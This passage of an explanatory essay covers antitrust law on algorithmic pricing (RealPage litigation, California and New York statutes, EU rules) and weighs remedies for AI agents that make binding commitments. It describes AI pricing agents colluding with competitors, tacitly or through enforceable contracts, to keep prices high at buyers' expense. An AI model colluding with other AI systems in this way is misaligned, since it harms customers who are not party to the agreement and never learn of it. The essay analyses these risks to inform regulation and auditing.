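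Antitrust law is easier to apply when competitors share software that pools their data. By 2023, plaintiffs had filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. American courts have disagreed about whether such arrangements are automatically illegal or illegal only if they are proven to have harmed competition, according to Davis Polk's *New laws regulating algorithmic pricing enacted New York and California*. Whether the software used competitors' information has been important in these cases. Yardi, another software company, successfully defended itself, according to Baker McKenzie's *State Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing*.

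California and New York have passed laws restricting pricing software. Since January 2026, California has banned the use or distribution of a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade (Arnold & Porter, 2025). The law also makes it an offence to coerce another company into adopting such a tool, and it makes lawsuits easier to start (Ryan, Loring and Lee, *Algorithmic Pricing Risk*, 2026). New York has banned landlords from setting rents on the advice of software that performs a "coordinating function". According to LexBlog, RealPage challenged that law as unconstitutional, and a court suspended its enforcement against the company.

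These laws deal mainly with shared tools. California's ban applies only where there is an agreement, so it would probably not cover two companies that separately used language models to set their prices.

European law has a similar gap. In its 2016 *Eturas* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered travel agencies that shared a booking system whose operator had announced a cap on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the announcement and did not object could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines add that a company cannot avoid liability by blaming its algorithm. Both rules help once there is some sign of coordination, but neither makes independent learning illegal. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of harm grew, companies might have to prove that their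 algorithms had not contributed to an infringement, and software suppliers might also become liable.

### Four remedies and what they would cost

**Limits on commitments.** A regulator could forbid a seller's agent from making promises that depend on a competitor's price. This would rule out the price-fixing commitment in the table without affecting the supplier and the retailer, who don't compete with each other. It would do nothing about the sellers in the simulations, which made no promises. The rule might also ban promises to beat a rival's price, which can restore competition. A wider ban on commitments between competitors could block beneficial ones, such as the depositor coalitions that prevented many of the bank runs simulated by Fu and colleagues, because the depositors were competing for the same cash.

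Publishing agents' commitments would let buyers and regulators see which ones restrict competition. It could also help competitors collude, because conditional commitments work best when the other side can read them. Since 2013, Germany has required petrol stations to report price changes immediately so that drivers can find cheap fuel, but the same data let pricing programs monitor rivals' prices. Confidential disclosure to a regulator would avoid this problem with little effect on useful agreements, though someone would have to review the reports.

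A rule that participants must compensate outsiders for any loss would separate the two kinds of agreement well. The sellers in the table could not pay the buyers 135 out of a gain of 60, while participants in an agreement that harms nobody else would owe nothing. However, it is hard to measure the loss and find those who bear it. Ten of the buyers never make a purchase at the high price, so the sellers would have no record of them. Requiring consent would also let a single outsider block a useful agreement or demand payment for allowing it. Asking customers one at a time would not protect them either, since each may accept a price-matching clause and ignore its effect on the others.

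Clark and Ershov suggest testing pricing programs against simulated competitors before companies use them, and flagging those that punish price cuts to keep prices high. These tests don't require evidence of an agreement. But a competitive seller may also respond to a price cut with one of its own, so a strict test could discourage ordinary competition. If a program uses a language model, auditors would have to test it with the company's exact instructions, because a few words can change prices substantially. They would also have to consider whom the cooperation harms, because the threat of punishment for cheating sustains cartels but also keeps suppliers honest.

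Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, proposes publishing a "mechanism card" for each system that helps agents cooperate, listing the system's guarantees, test results and known safety failures. Tewolde also wants tests to identify who gains and who loses from the cooperation. A card would leave agents free to make useful agreements, but it would protect outsiders only if a platform or regulator acted on the information in it.

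### Is more power to commit a good thing?

The case for giving agents more power to commit is that a lack of it already causes bank runs, broken deals and conflicts that everyone would prefer to avoid. Withholding that power would not protect buyers from tacit collusion, which needs no binding promises. Outsiders could also use commitments. For example, buyers' agents might bind themselves to place all their orders with the first seller to cut its price. Customers could seldom organise this themselves, but their agents might do it easily.

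The opposing argument is that distrust between cartel members protects everybody else. In the table, a seller that cheats gains 40 at once but loses 30 in every later round if the other seller responds by charging the low price forever. Without a commitment device, the sellers can sustain the high price through this threat only if the probability of another round is at least 4/7, or about 57 per cent. A binding agreement removes that condition, so the sellers could fix the price of a single large contract even if they never expected to meet again. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew, but a contract enforced by software could bind dozens of them. In the auction attack that Landis and Schwartzbach describe, bidders use contracts to take nearly all the seller's revenue in a single sale.

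Commitments between agents are easiest to defend when everyone they affect can refuse them, as in most deals between a supplier and a customer. Agreements between competitors who sell to the same buyers are the hardest to defend, because the buyers are not party to them and may never learn that they exist.
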